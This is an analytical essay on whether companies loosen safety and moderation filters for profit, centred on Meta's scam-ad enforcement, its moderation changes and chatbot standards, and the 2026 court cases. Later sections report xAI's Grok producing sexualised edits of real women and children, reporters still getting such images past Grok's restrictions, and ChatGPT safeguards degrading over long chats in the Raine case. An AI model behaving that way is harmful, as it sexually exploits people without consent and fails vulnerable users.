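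One of Stigler's examples was the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. States where the railways' average haul was longer, and where trucks competed with them less, allowed heavier trucks. The pattern fits his theory, but it doesn't show what the railways did in each state to bring it about. According to a retrospective in ProMarket, overclaiming is perhaps the most notable weakness of Stigler's article.

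In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) set a high standard of evidence for capture. By their definition, capture occurs when an industry, through its own intent and action, repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Showing that the industry benefited is not enough, because drift, coincidence, a mistake or even good regulation could also explain the benefit. They apply the same standard to "cultural capture", in which regulators come to think like the people they regulate.

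Their standard can be turned into four questions about a safety filter:

1. What would the filter stop if it served everyone it affects? The answer has to be specific enough that someone could show it to be wrong, for example a threshold based on stated costs for each error.
2. Has the filter moved away from that point, towards the interests of those who gain when it is loose? The stored samples and dated rules described above can answer this.
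3. Did those who gain knowingly act to move it? Evidence might include an instruction from the sales department, a cut to the review budget or a threat to replace the evaluator.
4. Did their action plausibly cause a substantial part of the change, or would the filter have loosened anyway?

Using the word is justified only after establishing all four conditions, and establishing the first requires a benchmark that survives criticism. The platform in the invented example meets the first two conditions but fails the third, because its team only miscounted. If an analyst had told the sales director about the unreported frauds, and the director had cancelled the random checks to protect revenue, the platform would have met the third condition. The fourth would depend on whether the checks would have led the team to tighten the filter.

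The test also requires someone whose job is to check the filter, such as a safety team, an outside evaluator or a regulator. If a company sets its own filter and nobody has that job, there is no one to capture, so "conflict of interest" is the more accurate term.

Outsiders often can't answer the third question because the evidence is in internal documents. Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard may miss some real cases, but think careless accusations are currently the more common error. Another essay in ProMarket notes that there are no agreed warning signs of capture. The experiments on bias also suggest that a checker can favor the builder without anyone intending it, so a filter that doesn't meet the third condition may be just as loose as one that does.

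Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when regulation still does more good than having none, and strong when the public would be better off abolishing or completely replacing it. They use "corrosive capture" for when firms get rules or enforcement weakened, the kind that matters most for a permissive filter. A weakly captured fraud filter still stops some frauds, so the sensible response is to repair it and change who controls it rather than switch it off.

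## What happened to Meta's scam-advertising filter?

Outsiders seldom learn whether a company weighed revenue when it set a filter. They know more about Meta's filter against scam advertising because Reuters saw internal documents that the company's finance, lobbying, engineering and safety teams wrote over about four years. Reuters's articles from November and December 2025, which the Pulitzer Prizes republished, cover how much Meta earned from scam ads, how much revenue the enforcement team could cost the company, and which customers staff considered too valuable to punish. Andy Stone, Meta's spokesman, replied that the documents "present a selective view that distorts Meta's approach to fraud and scams". Reuters did choose which passages to quote, but Stone mostly disputed what the figures meant and seldom whether they were real.

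### What the scam ads earned

In late 2024, Meta projected that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in 10.1% of its revenue for the year, or about $16 billion. The figure included ads for illegal casinos and banned medical products as well as scams. Meta spokesman Andy Stone called it "rough and overly-inclusive" because it also included many legitimate ads. He said the company had since arrived at a lower number, but declined to give it.

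A few months later, Rima Amin, a Meta manager who works on security policy, told a London advertising conference that "real scams" "might" have made up 3–4% of revenue in 2024, according to The Media Leader's *Meta admits revenue from fraud and scam ads ‘might’ have accounted for* (2026). She said the 10% figure also included suspicious ads that nobody had proved fraudulent, and ads from honest businesses that scammers seemed to have copied.

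Her range is close to another internal estimate. In late 2024, staff estimated that "higher risk" scam ads, those with clear signs of fraud, brought in about $7 billion a year, a little over 4% of Meta's 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion. The two sides are therefore closer than their public argument suggests, and even 3% would be about $5 billion a year.

Staff also estimated that users saw these higher-risk ads 15 billion times a day. At $7 billion a year, Meta earned about $1.28 per thousand views. Users probably lost more than that to the scams, given that Meta's safety staff estimated in May 2025 that its platforms played a part in a third of all successful scams in the United States.

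### Which advertisers could stay

Staff called the surcharges for suspected scammers below the 95% threshold "penalty bids" and regarded them as a central part of the effort against scams. They expected Meta to sell fewer scam ads but earn more on each, which would offset part of the lost revenue.

If Stone is right that ad revenue fell slightly in tests, the surcharge cost Meta a little compared with doing nothing. But when an advertiser is probably a fraud, the relevant comparison is with a ban, which would presumably have cost Meta more.

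In 2024, Meta found that more than half of the ads from Beijing Tengze Technology, one of its 200 largest advertisers, broke the rules against deceptive practices. Meta applied the surcharge instead of banning the company. It told Reuters that it later cut ties with the company, but gave no date. A reporter who went to look for the company's headquarters found that the address did not exist.

A platform can have an innocent reason to let a big spender, or "High Value Account", collect far more strikes than the eight that could end a small advertiser's account. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of honest ads, an honest advertiser that runs 50,000 ads will collect about 500 strikes. A limit based on the share of an advertiser's ads that break the rules would correct for this. A limit based on spending protects large advertisers whether or not they are honest.

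Some staff tried to draw attention to the worst cases. In 2025, one employee began a weekly report on the "Scammiest Scammer", the advertiser with the most user complaints about scams in the past week. Colleagues praised the idea, but when Reuters checked five of the accounts named in one report, two were still live more than six months after it came out. Meta took them down after Reuters asked about them.

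### The revenue guardrail

Financial interests had shaped the filter before Meta quantified them. In 2022, the company classed scam ads as a "low severity" problem and told staff to concentrate on fraudsters who posed as celebrities or big brands. Those scams could upset public figures and advertisers, which threatened engagement and revenue. Meta's self-interest thus made it stricter about scams that also hurt its customers, and left other victims with less protection. Meta then laid off everyone on the team that handled advertisers' complaints about brand misuse, and safety staff had to limit their use of computing power to leave more for virtual reality and AI. Stone acknowledged the layoffs, but said that Meta had since substantially expanded the staff working on scam ads.

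According to a February 2025 document, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers was not allowed to take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its total revenue in the first half of that year, or about $135 million of the $90 billion it earned in those six months. "Let's be cautious," the manager in charge wrote. "We have specific revenue guardrails." The limit counted revenue lost from blocking scams and from blocking harmless ads by mistake.

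Stone said that the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. Unlike a projection, a hard limit would have required the enforcement team to stop once it was reached. The manager's wording suggests a limit. But in 2025 Meta removed four fraudulent campaigns that had been bringing in $67 million a month. Losing that income for two months would have used up almost the entire allowance, so either the limit was flexible or other advertisers replaced much of the money.

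How tight the guardrail was depends on how much revenue Meta recovers when it blocks an ad, because the next bidder in the auction can take the ad's place. If Meta recovered nothing, the $135 million limit would let the team remove ads worth about 1.5% of the revenue from violating ads, going by the 10.1% estimate, or about 4–5% going by Amin's. If other advertisers made up nine-tenths of the loss, the team could remove ten times as much, but on the 10.1% estimate it would still have to leave about 85% of the violating revenue alone.

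The company did plan to reduce that revenue. In October 2024, executives presented Zuckerberg with what they called a moderate approach, which would concentrate on countries where they expected regulators to act soon. After the meeting, they settled on these targets for the share of revenue from scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods:

| Date | Share of revenue |
|---|---|
| 2024 (estimate) | 10.1% |
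| End of 2025 | 7.3% |
| End of 2026 | 6% |
| 2027 | 5.8% |

The planned cuts shrink from 2.8 percentage points in the first year to 0.2 in the last. Some slowing is reasonable, because each further cut wrongly bans a larger number of honest advertisers. But in a 2025 document, staff also worried that losing scam revenue abruptly could affect the company's business projections. That worry is about Meta's own income, because an honest shop is just as likely to be wrongly banned if the filter improves slowly.

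The choice of countries supports the same conclusion. A user in a country with a passive regulator can lose as much to a fake investment scheme as a user elsewhere, but would wait longer for protection under this plan. According to a November 2024 document, Meta's leadership had decided to act only in response to impending regulation, though Stone denied that this was company policy. At the time, the company expected fines well below its income from scam ads. But other documents show that Meta hoped to cut scam ads by as much as half in some markets in 2025, and that managers congratulated staff on their successes.

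### China, before and after

The closest thing to an experiment on the filter took place in China. The Chinese government blocks Facebook and Instagram but lets Chinese companies advertise on them to people abroad. Meta's revenue from those companies grew from $7.4 billion in 2022 to $18.4 billion in 2024. Meta calculated that about 19% of this money came from ads for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. It believed that roughly a quarter of all such ads on its platforms worldwide came from China.

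In April 2024, staff warned the leaders of Meta's safety operations that the harm was growing and that reducing it would take significant investment. Meta created an anti-fraud team for China, and within months the share had halved. Late that year, the team was "asked to pause" its work. A document attributed this to an "Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck". Meta then disbanded the team and shelved other measures that had worked in internal tests.

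| Period | What Meta did | Violating ads' share of China revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, before the crackdown | Ordinary enforcement | 19% |
| Second half of 2024 | Special team with stronger enforcement | Down to 9% |
| Mid-2025 | Ordinary enforcement again, with the team gone | About 16% |

Stone said Meta had always meant the team to be temporary and that Zuckerberg did not order it disbanded. According to Stone, Zuckerberg's instruction was to "redouble efforts" against scams everywhere, including China. Reuters could not establish what role Zuckerberg played.

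This test of the team's effect has obvious gaps, because Meta had no comparison group and changed several things at once. Meta had stopped admitting new Chinese ad agencies in 2023 because of the harm they caused, but lifted that freeze after the pivot to "unlock" revenue. Ads from the newly admitted agencies were soon bringing in $240 million a year, half of it from ads that broke the rules. Meta reimposed the freeze in late 2024, which Stone attributed to the high rate of misconduct. The season may also have affected the violating share, since honest shops advertise more before Christmas and so lower it. But a rival explanation would have to account for both the fall in that share while the team was at work and the rise after it stopped.

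Meta temporarily cut the share to 9% with the tools and staff it had in 2024, so the earlier 19% cannot have been the best it could do. But if revenue from compliant ads stayed the same, the cut reduced revenue from violating ads by 58% and total revenue from China by 11%, or about $2 billion a year before other advertisers took over the space. The guardrail of early 2025 would have allowed a loss of only about $270 million a year.

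In February 2025, managers dropped the goal of bringing Chinese ads up to the standard of ads from the rest of the world and decided instead to "maintain the % of global harm" from China. Stone later said that Meta wanted to focus its resources on the highest-risk harms to users worldwide. That could be a good reason if the same staff could prevent more damage elsewhere, and some of the banned Chinese ads, such as those for sex toys, were less harmful than investment fraud. But a quarter of the world's violating ads came from China, so Meta would need to show where the effort had gone and what it had achieved there.

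### Delayed review and "revenue impact"

Meta sells most of its Chinese ads through 11 large agencies. These recruit smaller agencies, which find the advertisers. Meta pays the large agencies a commission of about 10% and puts their accounts on an exemption list, a practice staff called "whitelisting" or "mistake prevention". When the automated systems flag an ad from one of these accounts, the ad stays up until a person has reviewed it. The review could take days, or never happen if reviewers were busy. Staff wrote that the delay was "adequate for scammers to accomplish their objectives". One of the agencies, Yinolink, advertised an "80% lower chance of suspension" on its website.

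The reporter Jeff Horwitz tested the system by buying ads that promised a 10% return every week. He bought them through small agencies that rented out protected accounts, after telling the agencies that he wanted to break Meta's rules. The ads ran for a week and reached more than 20,000 people. In an earlier attempt without a protected account, Meta's systems had shut down the flagged ads immediately. One reporter's ads are too few to measure how often this happens, but they confirm how the exemption works. Stone said that Meta forbids its Chinese partners to work with foreign resellers and that it would investigate.

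In May 2025, Meta's staff sampled Chinese ads during a rise in violations. They found 800 accounts that had run $28 million of violating ads in the previous month. Accounts with partner protections made up more than three-quarters of that spending. One employee asked whether Meta would punish the partners that controlled those accounts. A colleague answered no, because "the revenue impact is too high". The enforcement team proposed closing only the accounts that ran almost nothing but banned ads, which had spent $2.8 million of the $28 million. Before closing even those, the team wanted to check that the colleagues in charge of ad growth would not object.

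Stone said that these numbers were not final and that Meta had removed many dozens of accounts as a result. He gave no other figures. He also said that Meta's systems had blocked or removed 46 million ads from its Chinese partners over 18 months, usually before users saw them, and that the company cuts the commissions of partners with too many violations.

This exchange is the closest the documents come to the evidence of intent that Carpenter and Moss require for capture. The percentages alone could reflect a change of priorities or a mistake, but here someone gave revenue as the reason for not enforcing a rule. The decision's effect on the total is less clear. The $28 million was perhaps a ninth of what violating Chinese ads were bringing in each month, if revenue was still at its 2024 level. Staff also expected the advertisers to move to other accounts if Meta closed these, and concluded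 that "the revenue will return".

Google and TikTok also sell ads through Chinese agencies, so they had a similar incentive to be permissive, but they were less permissive than Meta. Propellerfish, a consultancy that Meta hired to study the Chinese market, reported that would-be abusers saw Meta's enforcement as inconsistent. It described TikTok as stricter and said that Google demanded thorough identity checks. Money alone therefore does not explain why Meta's filter was so loose.

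### The pledge to verify advertisers

Identity checks make it harder for banned advertisers to return under another name. Google began introducing them for all advertisers in 2020 and said in 2025 that it had verified more than 90% of its advertisers. Meta's staff thought the company could introduce such checks in any country within six weeks. They estimated that this would cost about $2 billion, and that Meta could also lose up to 4.8% of its total revenue from advertisers it would have to turn away.

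Meta chose a "reactive only" approach, under which it would accept universal verification only where the law required it. Its efforts to make scams harder for Japanese regulators to find were part of the same strategy. Policy staff had planned to announce verification for everyone in the first half of 2025, but Meta's leadership changed its mind and the company cancelled the announcement. Stone disputed that Meta had tried to stall regulation. He called verification "not a silver bullet" and said other tools were more effective.

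Meta's own tests partly support him. In Taiwan and Singapore, where the law requires verification, scam ads immediately fell by as much as 29%, a useful reduction, though most kept running. Many of the blocked ads then appeared more often in other countries and did their harm there. This gives some reason to doubt verification in a single country, but it is a much better argument for introducing verification everywhere.

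In March 2026, the company went some way towards doing so. Meta (2026) promised that verified advertisers would bring in 90% of its ad revenue by the end of the year, up from 70%. The figure was 55% in 2024. The remaining 10% is to come from low-risk businesses, "like your local ice cream shop".

Because the target is a share of revenue, Meta can meet most of it by verifying its biggest customers. According to the internal documents, the Chinese fraud usually came from small and medium-sized businesses. A tenth of Meta's revenue in 2024 would have been about $16 billion, roughly as much as its highest estimate for scams and banned goods together. The pledge will therefore reduce fraud much more if Meta is right about which businesses are low-risk, and that judgement is a filter that Meta sets. Verified advertisers can also cheat. Propellerfish found that fraudsters used AI to fake documents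 in case Meta asked for them.

In November 2026, Sezen Yeşil, Meta's public policy director for Türkiye and Azerbaijan, said that half of "our advertisers" were now verified, according to Haberler's *Meta reklamverenlerin yüzde 90'ını doğrulamayı hedefliyor* (2026). This figure counts advertisers, not revenue, and may cover only Türkiye. If Meta verified large advertisers first, the verified half could bring in far more than half of the revenue. The figure is therefore compatible with Meta either keeping or missing its promise.

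On 3 December, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta had failed to take effective measures against scam ads on Facebook and Instagram (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission wrote that the risk had "remained largely unchanged" over Meta's first four annual risk assessments, and it suggested advertiser verification as one remedy. Meta can still contest the finding.

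Stone answered, "We flat out reject this" (Markovic, 2026, *Meta risks hefty EU fine over millions of scam ads on Facebook*). He pointed to the 159 million scam ads that Meta removed in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. Neither number measures what the filter missed. The 92% is a share of the ads that Meta removed, so it excludes scam ads that Meta never removed. The number of removals can also rise simply because scammers submit more ads.

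Meta has offered one measure that does concern missed scams. In November 2025, Stone said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% over 18 months. Reports could have fallen because there were fewer scams, or because users had given up on reporting them, which they had some reason to do. In 2023, safety staff estimated that users were sending about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters who had messaged them, and that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96%. The staff's goal was to bring that down to 75%. Those reports were about messages, not ads, but the Commission also found that Meta's tools for reporting scam ads were inadequate. A random sample of the ads users see would be better evidence.

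### Companies that advertisers pay to check their ads

Advertisers also need protection, since they may pay for ads that only bots load or that appear next to abusive material. Many hire a verification company such as DoubleVerify or Integral Ad Science. In this market, the company that builds the filter is not the platform that sells the advertising space, and the advertisers who pay for the filter are among those it should protect.

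Complaints about permissive filters have continued under that arrangement. In February 2025, Adalytics, a firm that investigates online advertising, reported that ads for major brands had appeared on an image-sharing site that had hosted child sexual abuse material. In March, it reported that verification tools had failed for years to keep ads away from bots, including bots that openly identify themselves and so should be the easiest to catch.

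DoubleVerify called the March report inaccurate and misleading, and sued Adalytics for defamation. It argued that Adalytics had looked only at whether an ad reached a bot, and that a second check later removes bot traffic from the total that advertisers pay for. If so, the bots that the first filter misses cost advertisers little.

Both sides have a commercial interest in the answer. Verification companies generally charge by the number of ads they handle, so they have little reason to want fewer, although customers who discover they have paid for bots may leave. Adalytics sells services to advertisers and benefits when they distrust the existing tools. The billing dispute is easier to settle than the one over Meta's scams because an advertiser can compare the bot visits with its bills.

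## Do social platforms and chatbot makers loosen their content rules for gain?

Meta kept its scam-ad thresholds private but publicly announced that it was loosening its filter for ordinary posts. In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg said the automated systems on Facebook and Instagram would focus on illegal and severe violations instead of looking for every kind. Meta would act on milder violations only after someone reported a post. It would also require the filters to be more confident before they removed content. The changes were meant to reduce mistakes, since the filters, Zuckerberg said, "take down a lot of content that they shouldn't". Meta also narrowed its definition of hateful conduct, so users may now claim, for example, that gay or transgender people are mentally ill.

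### Mistakes and harmful posts since the change

In December 2024, Meta was removing millions of posts a day and estimated that one or two in ten of these removals may have been mistakes. Meta announced in its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) that it had since halved its mistakes in the United States. It had switched off systems that made too many errors, improved others and raised thresholds. In its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta reported that the reduction had passed 75%.

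A filter that acts less often makes fewer mistakes even if it is no more accurate. EMARKETER's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports that Meta took down 3.4 million hateful posts in the first quarter of 2025, compared with 7.4 million a year earlier. Its actions against bullying fell from 7.9 million to 5.1 million. If two in ten of the earlier hate-speech removals were mistakes, avoiding them all would explain about 1.5 million of the 4 million drop. Mistakes could explain the whole drop only if more than half of the earlier removals were wrong.

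People may have posted less hate, and the narrower definition no longer covered some of what they posted. But Meta probably also left up many posts that it would once have correctly removed, as Zuckerberg had said it would.

Meta nevertheless reported that the prevalence of most kinds of harmful content had hardly changed. The largest exception was violent and graphic content on Facebook. The later figures in the table come from Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) and *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), and from the enforcement report for the first half of 2026.

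| Quarter | Share of views on Facebook | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Q1 2025 | About 0.09% | More people shared such content, and Meta was trying to make fewer mistakes |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new training and procedures for the reviewers who label samples |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automatic detection |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

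The measured share of violent content tripled in a year and a half. Meta's explanations are plausible, and a change in labelling can raise the figure without changing what people see. But it also makes earlier and later figures hard to compare, so they can't be used to show that looser enforcement was harmless. The drop at the end of 2025 is more informative. Meta cut the share by about a fifth in one quarter by adjusting its detection, so how much violent content people see depends partly on how Meta sets its filter.

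SMEX, a digital-rights organisation in Beirut, objected that the new rules also changed what Meta counts as hate speech. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *More Transparency and Less Spin* (2025) had warned that enforcement could stop in 97% of key areas. Meta's figures don't show a change that drastic, but they could hardly show a drop in enforcement against posts that the rules no longer cover.

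The later data on mistakes are better. Precision on Instagram rose from just over 87% in the third quarter of 2025 to about 92% by mid-2026, while precision on Facebook stayed at about 90%. A bug briefly more than doubled the number of false positives in late 2025. Meta cautions that its labellers sometimes err and that the measure does not yet cover every kind of enforcement.

### The case for removing less

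Meta estimated that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items that people produced in the third quarter of 2025. Even that small share could mean up to 100 million wrongful removals for every 100 billion items.

Strict filters often do the most harm to the people they are meant to protect. A gay user who quotes an insult to answer it uses the same words as the person who insulted him. EFF, an American digital-rights group, welcomed Meta's admission that automated flagging had caused "all sorts of mistakes", and pointed to reports that Meta had heavily censored LGBTQ+ content. It supported more freedom of expression whatever the political motive, but hoped Meta would apply the lighter rules uniformly.

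Human Rights Watch had found a similar problem in 2023, when it reviewed 1,050 removals and other restrictions on posts about Israel and Palestine. It judged that Meta had suppressed peaceful support for Palestinians in 1,049 of them. Because users submitted these cases, they can't be used to estimate how often Meta made such mistakes, but they do show that over-removal can silence people during a war.

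Flagging too much causes problems even for the gravest crimes. Meta sends reports of suspected child exploitation to a national clearing house, which passes them to the police. Meta sent over 1.7 million reports in the first quarter of 2025 and over 2.6 million in the fourth. Jonathan Talley, who commands New Mexico's unit on internet crimes against children, testified that most of Meta's reports were "junk tips". According to the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), officers needed a warrant to open about 75% of the reports because nobody at Meta had looked at the material first. Working through these reports may delay detectives in reaching a child in danger.

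These reasons strongly support a more accurate filter and, to a lesser extent, a looser one. R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, read the fall in mistakes as a sign that Meta's new approach could be working. The weakest part of that approach is its reliance on user reports for milder violations. A user has to see and report the post before Meta acts, and Meta then has to handle the report properly. In 2023, it mostly failed to do so with reports of scam messages.

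### Can anyone tell the motives apart?

A month before Zuckerberg's announcement, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote that "our error rates are too high", according to The Post Millennial, a conservative news site. Zuckerberg told the podcaster Joe Rogan that political pressure had made Facebook too strict, especially when the Biden administration was promoting Covid vaccines.

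The announcement also came two weeks before Donald Trump returned to the presidency. Trump had threatened Zuckerberg with prison, and when a reporter asked whether those threats had led to the change, Trump answered "probably". Zuckerberg singled out immigration and gender as topics on which Meta would drop restrictions, and both mattered to the incoming government. MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative campaign group, noted that Meta published its first results during the trial of an antitrust case brought by the Federal Trade Commission, which was also investigating censorship by technology companies. The case could have forced Meta to sell Instagram and WhatsApp, so political goodwill was worth a great deal of money to the company, and its political and commercial motives are hard to separate.

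A platform that loosens its rules for profit risks losing advertisers, who do not want their brands next to abuse. In July 2020, more than 1,000 companies stopped advertising on Facebook to protest against hate speech, and Facebook responded by banning more kinds of hateful ads and promising to label some posts that broke its rules. Advertisers also left X, formerly Twitter, after Elon Musk bought it and loosened its moderation.

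But pressure from advertisers has limits. Facebook's revenue still grew by 22% in the quarter after the boycott began, because most of its income came from millions of smaller advertisers. In January 2025, Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, told investors that the new content rules had not noticeably affected advertisers' spending.

The evidence therefore fits a mixture of all three motives. Raising thresholds on every topic is what a company worried about mistakes would do. Singling out immigration and gender for looser rules looks more political. No evidence as direct as the scam-ad team's "revenue guardrails" has emerged for the January decision, so profit has not been established as its motive.

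### Cross-check and the accounts Meta protected

Business interests are easier to see in cross-check, Facebook's exemption list for posts. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that the list had covered 5.8 million users in 2020. Before that report, Facebook had told its Oversight Board that the system applied to only a small number of decisions.

In the best-known case, in 2019, the footballer Neymar posted intimate pictures of a woman without her consent after she had accused him of rape. Ordinary moderators could not delete the post because of his protected status, and it had about 56 million views before Facebook took it down. Facebook usually removed accounts for such posts, but Neymar kept his. Facebook later signed a deal with him to stream games on its platform.

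In its 2022 opinion, the Board criticised the role of business interests but accepted that journalists and activists could need a second review, because their posts often resemble violations. It asked Meta to keep these users on a separate list from business partners and to hide severe violations during review. Meta accepted most of the recommendations in whole or in part, but refused to mark protected accounts publicly.

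Celebrities' posts bring Meta viewers, and wrongly removing one embarrasses the company in a way that an unknown user's complaint does not. To avoid that embarrassment, Meta put more effort into preventing wrongful removals of famous people's posts, while the rule-breaking posts of theirs that it missed reached the largest audiences.

### Meta's rules for its chatbots

Advertisers watch what appears beside their ads, so their pressure has little effect on private conversations with chatbots, where written rules matter more. In August 2025, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on a Meta document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". It set out what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable behaviour when building and training the company's chatbots. Meta's chief ethicist and its legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved it.

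The standards allowed a chatbot to engage a child in "romantic or sensual" conversation and to describe a child's appearance as attractive, but prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. They also allowed false medical information and some racist arguments. These rules set an outer limit, so the document could fairly note that its examples were not necessarily ideal or even preferable answers. The limit itself was the problem, because a filter trained to these standards would treat a romantic conversation with a child as correct.

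Meta confirmed the document was genuine and removed the passages about children after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman Andy Stone called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and admitted that enforcement had been uneven. Several departments had approved the 200-page document with those passages in it, though an error is still possible in a document of that length.

Horwitz also reported, citing people familiar with the meetings, that Zuckerberg had scolded product managers for launching digital companions too cautiously and complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. Meta did not comment on this. The sources did not connect his complaint to the passages on children, so their account shows a general push for looser chatbots, not an order to write those rules.

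In January 2026, Reuters reported on more documents from New Mexico's child-safety lawsuit. According to these, child-safety staff objected in early 2024 to romantic chatbots that posed as minors, and Zuckerberg wanted a less restrictive approach than staff proposed. Stone replied that the state had picked its documents selectively, and that even these showed Zuckerberg had directed that explicit chatbots not be available to younger users. Both accounts can be true, but the staff's objections show that managers knew of the risk well over a year before Meta withdrew the passages.

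### Grok and the paid image editor

xAI, Musk's AI company and the owner of X, offered sexual content as part of its product. Its image generator had included a "spicy" setting since August 2025. In late December, users of X discovered that xAI's chatbot, Grok, would edit photographs of real women to show them in bikinis or transparent clothes and post the results publicly. Some of the pictures showed children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

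On 9 January 2026, X restricted Grok's image tools on the platform to paying subscribers. The company argued that this would make it easier to hold lawbreakers accountable, and a payment card does help identify a user. But subscribers could still make the same pictures, and non-subscribers could still use the separate Grok app. The British prime minister's spokesman said the restriction had turned the making of unlawful images into "a premium service".

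Like Meta's surcharge on suspected fraudsters, the restriction gave the company more to lose by blocking the abusers who stayed.

Five days later, X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes for anyone, including subscribers. During those five days, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and Britain's media regulator and California's attorney general opened investigations. The sequence suggests that government action achieved more than the fee did, although in early February Reuters reporters could still get Grok to produce sexualised pictures of people even after telling it that those people had not consented.

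Musk called the criticism an excuse for censorship. CNN, citing an unnamed source, reported that shortly before the episode he had complained to xAI staff about restrictions on the image generator. He may have sincerely objected to censorship, but his company was also selling the tool.

### The Raine family's case against OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. In October they amended their complaint to allege that the company had deliberately weakened its rules on self-harm to keep users engaged.

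They pointed to three versions of OpenAI's published or internal guidelines:

| Date | Rule on self-harm, according to the complaint |
|---|---|
| 2022 | ChatGPT should refuse to discuss it |
| May 2024 | ChatGPT should stay in the conversation and help the user feel heard, without encouraging self-harm |
| February 2025 | Self-harm moves from the list of prohibited content to a list of risky situations that call for care |

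According to the complaint, Adam's use then rose from a few dozen messages a day in January to about 300 in April. That fits the parents' account, but a teenager whose crisis was deepening might have written more whatever the chatbot's rules were.

Companies also have a good reason to change rules that tell a chatbot only to refuse. Someone who admits to suicidal thoughts and gets a curt refusal may not tell anyone else. Changing such a rule can make the chatbot both more humane and more engaging, and readers can't tell from the new text alone which effect the company wanted.

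In November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. It said that he had been at risk for years, that he had broken its terms of use and bypassed its safeguards, and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. The case was then still at the pleadings stage, and no court had decided why OpenAI changed its rules.

In August, OpenAI had already acknowledged a different weakness, which was that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could become less reliable in long ones. If that is what happened in Adam's conversations, the filter loosened as a chat went on, though no rule was written to allow it. The company would still have had a motive to be slow in finding the fault, since an engaging product produces long conversations.

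In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health problems, and that this had made it less useful and enjoyable for many people who didn't have them. He said new tools would let OpenAI safely relax the restrictions in most cases.

### What the 2026 trials decided

Courts heard evidence on Meta's conduct in four major cases in 2026, but no jury decided whether Meta had set a filter too loosely. American law largely shields platforms from liability for what their users post, so New Mexico's lawyers built their child-safety case on Meta's "own illegal conduct, not content moderation", according to the New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026).

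| Case | Who decided | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| New Mexico, child safety, March | Jury | Meta misled young users about risks and dealt with them unconscionably; $375 million |
| The same case, August | Judge | Meta's platforms are a public nuisance; $567 million and five years of supervised changes |
| Los Angeles, one young woman | Jury, upheld by a judge in June | Meta and Google harmed her mental health through addictive design; $6 million |
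| Oakland, 29 states, August | Nobody, because Meta settled | About $17 billion and new child-safety measures |
| New Mexico, Facebook's public statements, September | Jury | 26 of 29 statements were misleading; a judge later set a penalty of $25 billion |

In the March case, the jury considered statements by Zuckerberg, Instagram's head Adam Mosseri and Meta's head of safety, Antigone Davis, as well as what Meta had failed to disclose, including its trouble keeping out children under 13, according to CBS News. The judge told jurors to count the minors who would have stayed off the platforms if they had been properly informed of the risks. The jurors counted 37,500 and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 per user on each of two counts, as KANW's *Santa Fe jury awards New Mexico $375M in Meta child exploitation case* (2026) reported.

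The judge's findings in August give more detail on what people inside Meta knew. In a 2019 analysis, staff found that 26% of the accounts Instagram recommended to "groomers" (adults who seek out children for abuse) belonged to teenagers. In October 2020, an employee wrote that the "People You May Know" feature was responsible for 80% of improper connections between adults and minors. A 2018 internal report described endless scrolling and automatic playback as "addictive-like".

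These documents concern recommendations and design more than filters, but a recommendation system that keeps introducing adults to children undoes some of what a filter achieves. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court also found that Meta's enforcement reports did not adequately disclose the risks to young people. Nathaniel Lubin, an expert witness, had testified that the reports measure Meta's success by its own ability to detect problems. The same criticism applies to the prevalence figures above.

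The judge accepted that Meta provides a valuable service and shares responsibility with other companies. Snapchat, for instance, is the main platform for sexual blackmail. Meta's experts disputed that social media causes mental illness, but the judge found their approach too restrictive. Only one paragraph of the findings is about chatbots. It reports an expert's warning that adults and adolescents can draw chatbots into sexualised conversations.

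The Los Angeles verdict concerned how Meta and Google had designed their services (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). The Oakland jury was only advisory, according to Stanciuc's *The Meta social media trial* (2026), and the settlement ended the trial before the jury could give an opinion.

The September verdict is the most relevant to content moderation. *Potential $219 billion penalty* (Hendricks, 2026) lists five categories of statement: users' control of their data, misinformation, hate speech, equal enforcement of the rules, and Facebook's investigation after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained users' data. The jury found wilful violations in all five, along with unconscionable practices. The finding on equal enforcement means that Facebook misled the public about whether everyone faced the same rules, which supports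 the Oversight Board's criticism of cross-check.

The jury also sided with Meta on a few points. Schuettler (2026) reports in *New Mexico jury finds Facebook liable for deceiving users about privacy protections* that the jury was not persuaded that Facebook had made false claims about removing harmful content, including Covid misinformation. New Mexico's lawyers had argued that Facebook tolerated harmful posts because they were profitable. The jury's findings of deception do not establish that motive, since a company can mislead people about its rules for many reasons.

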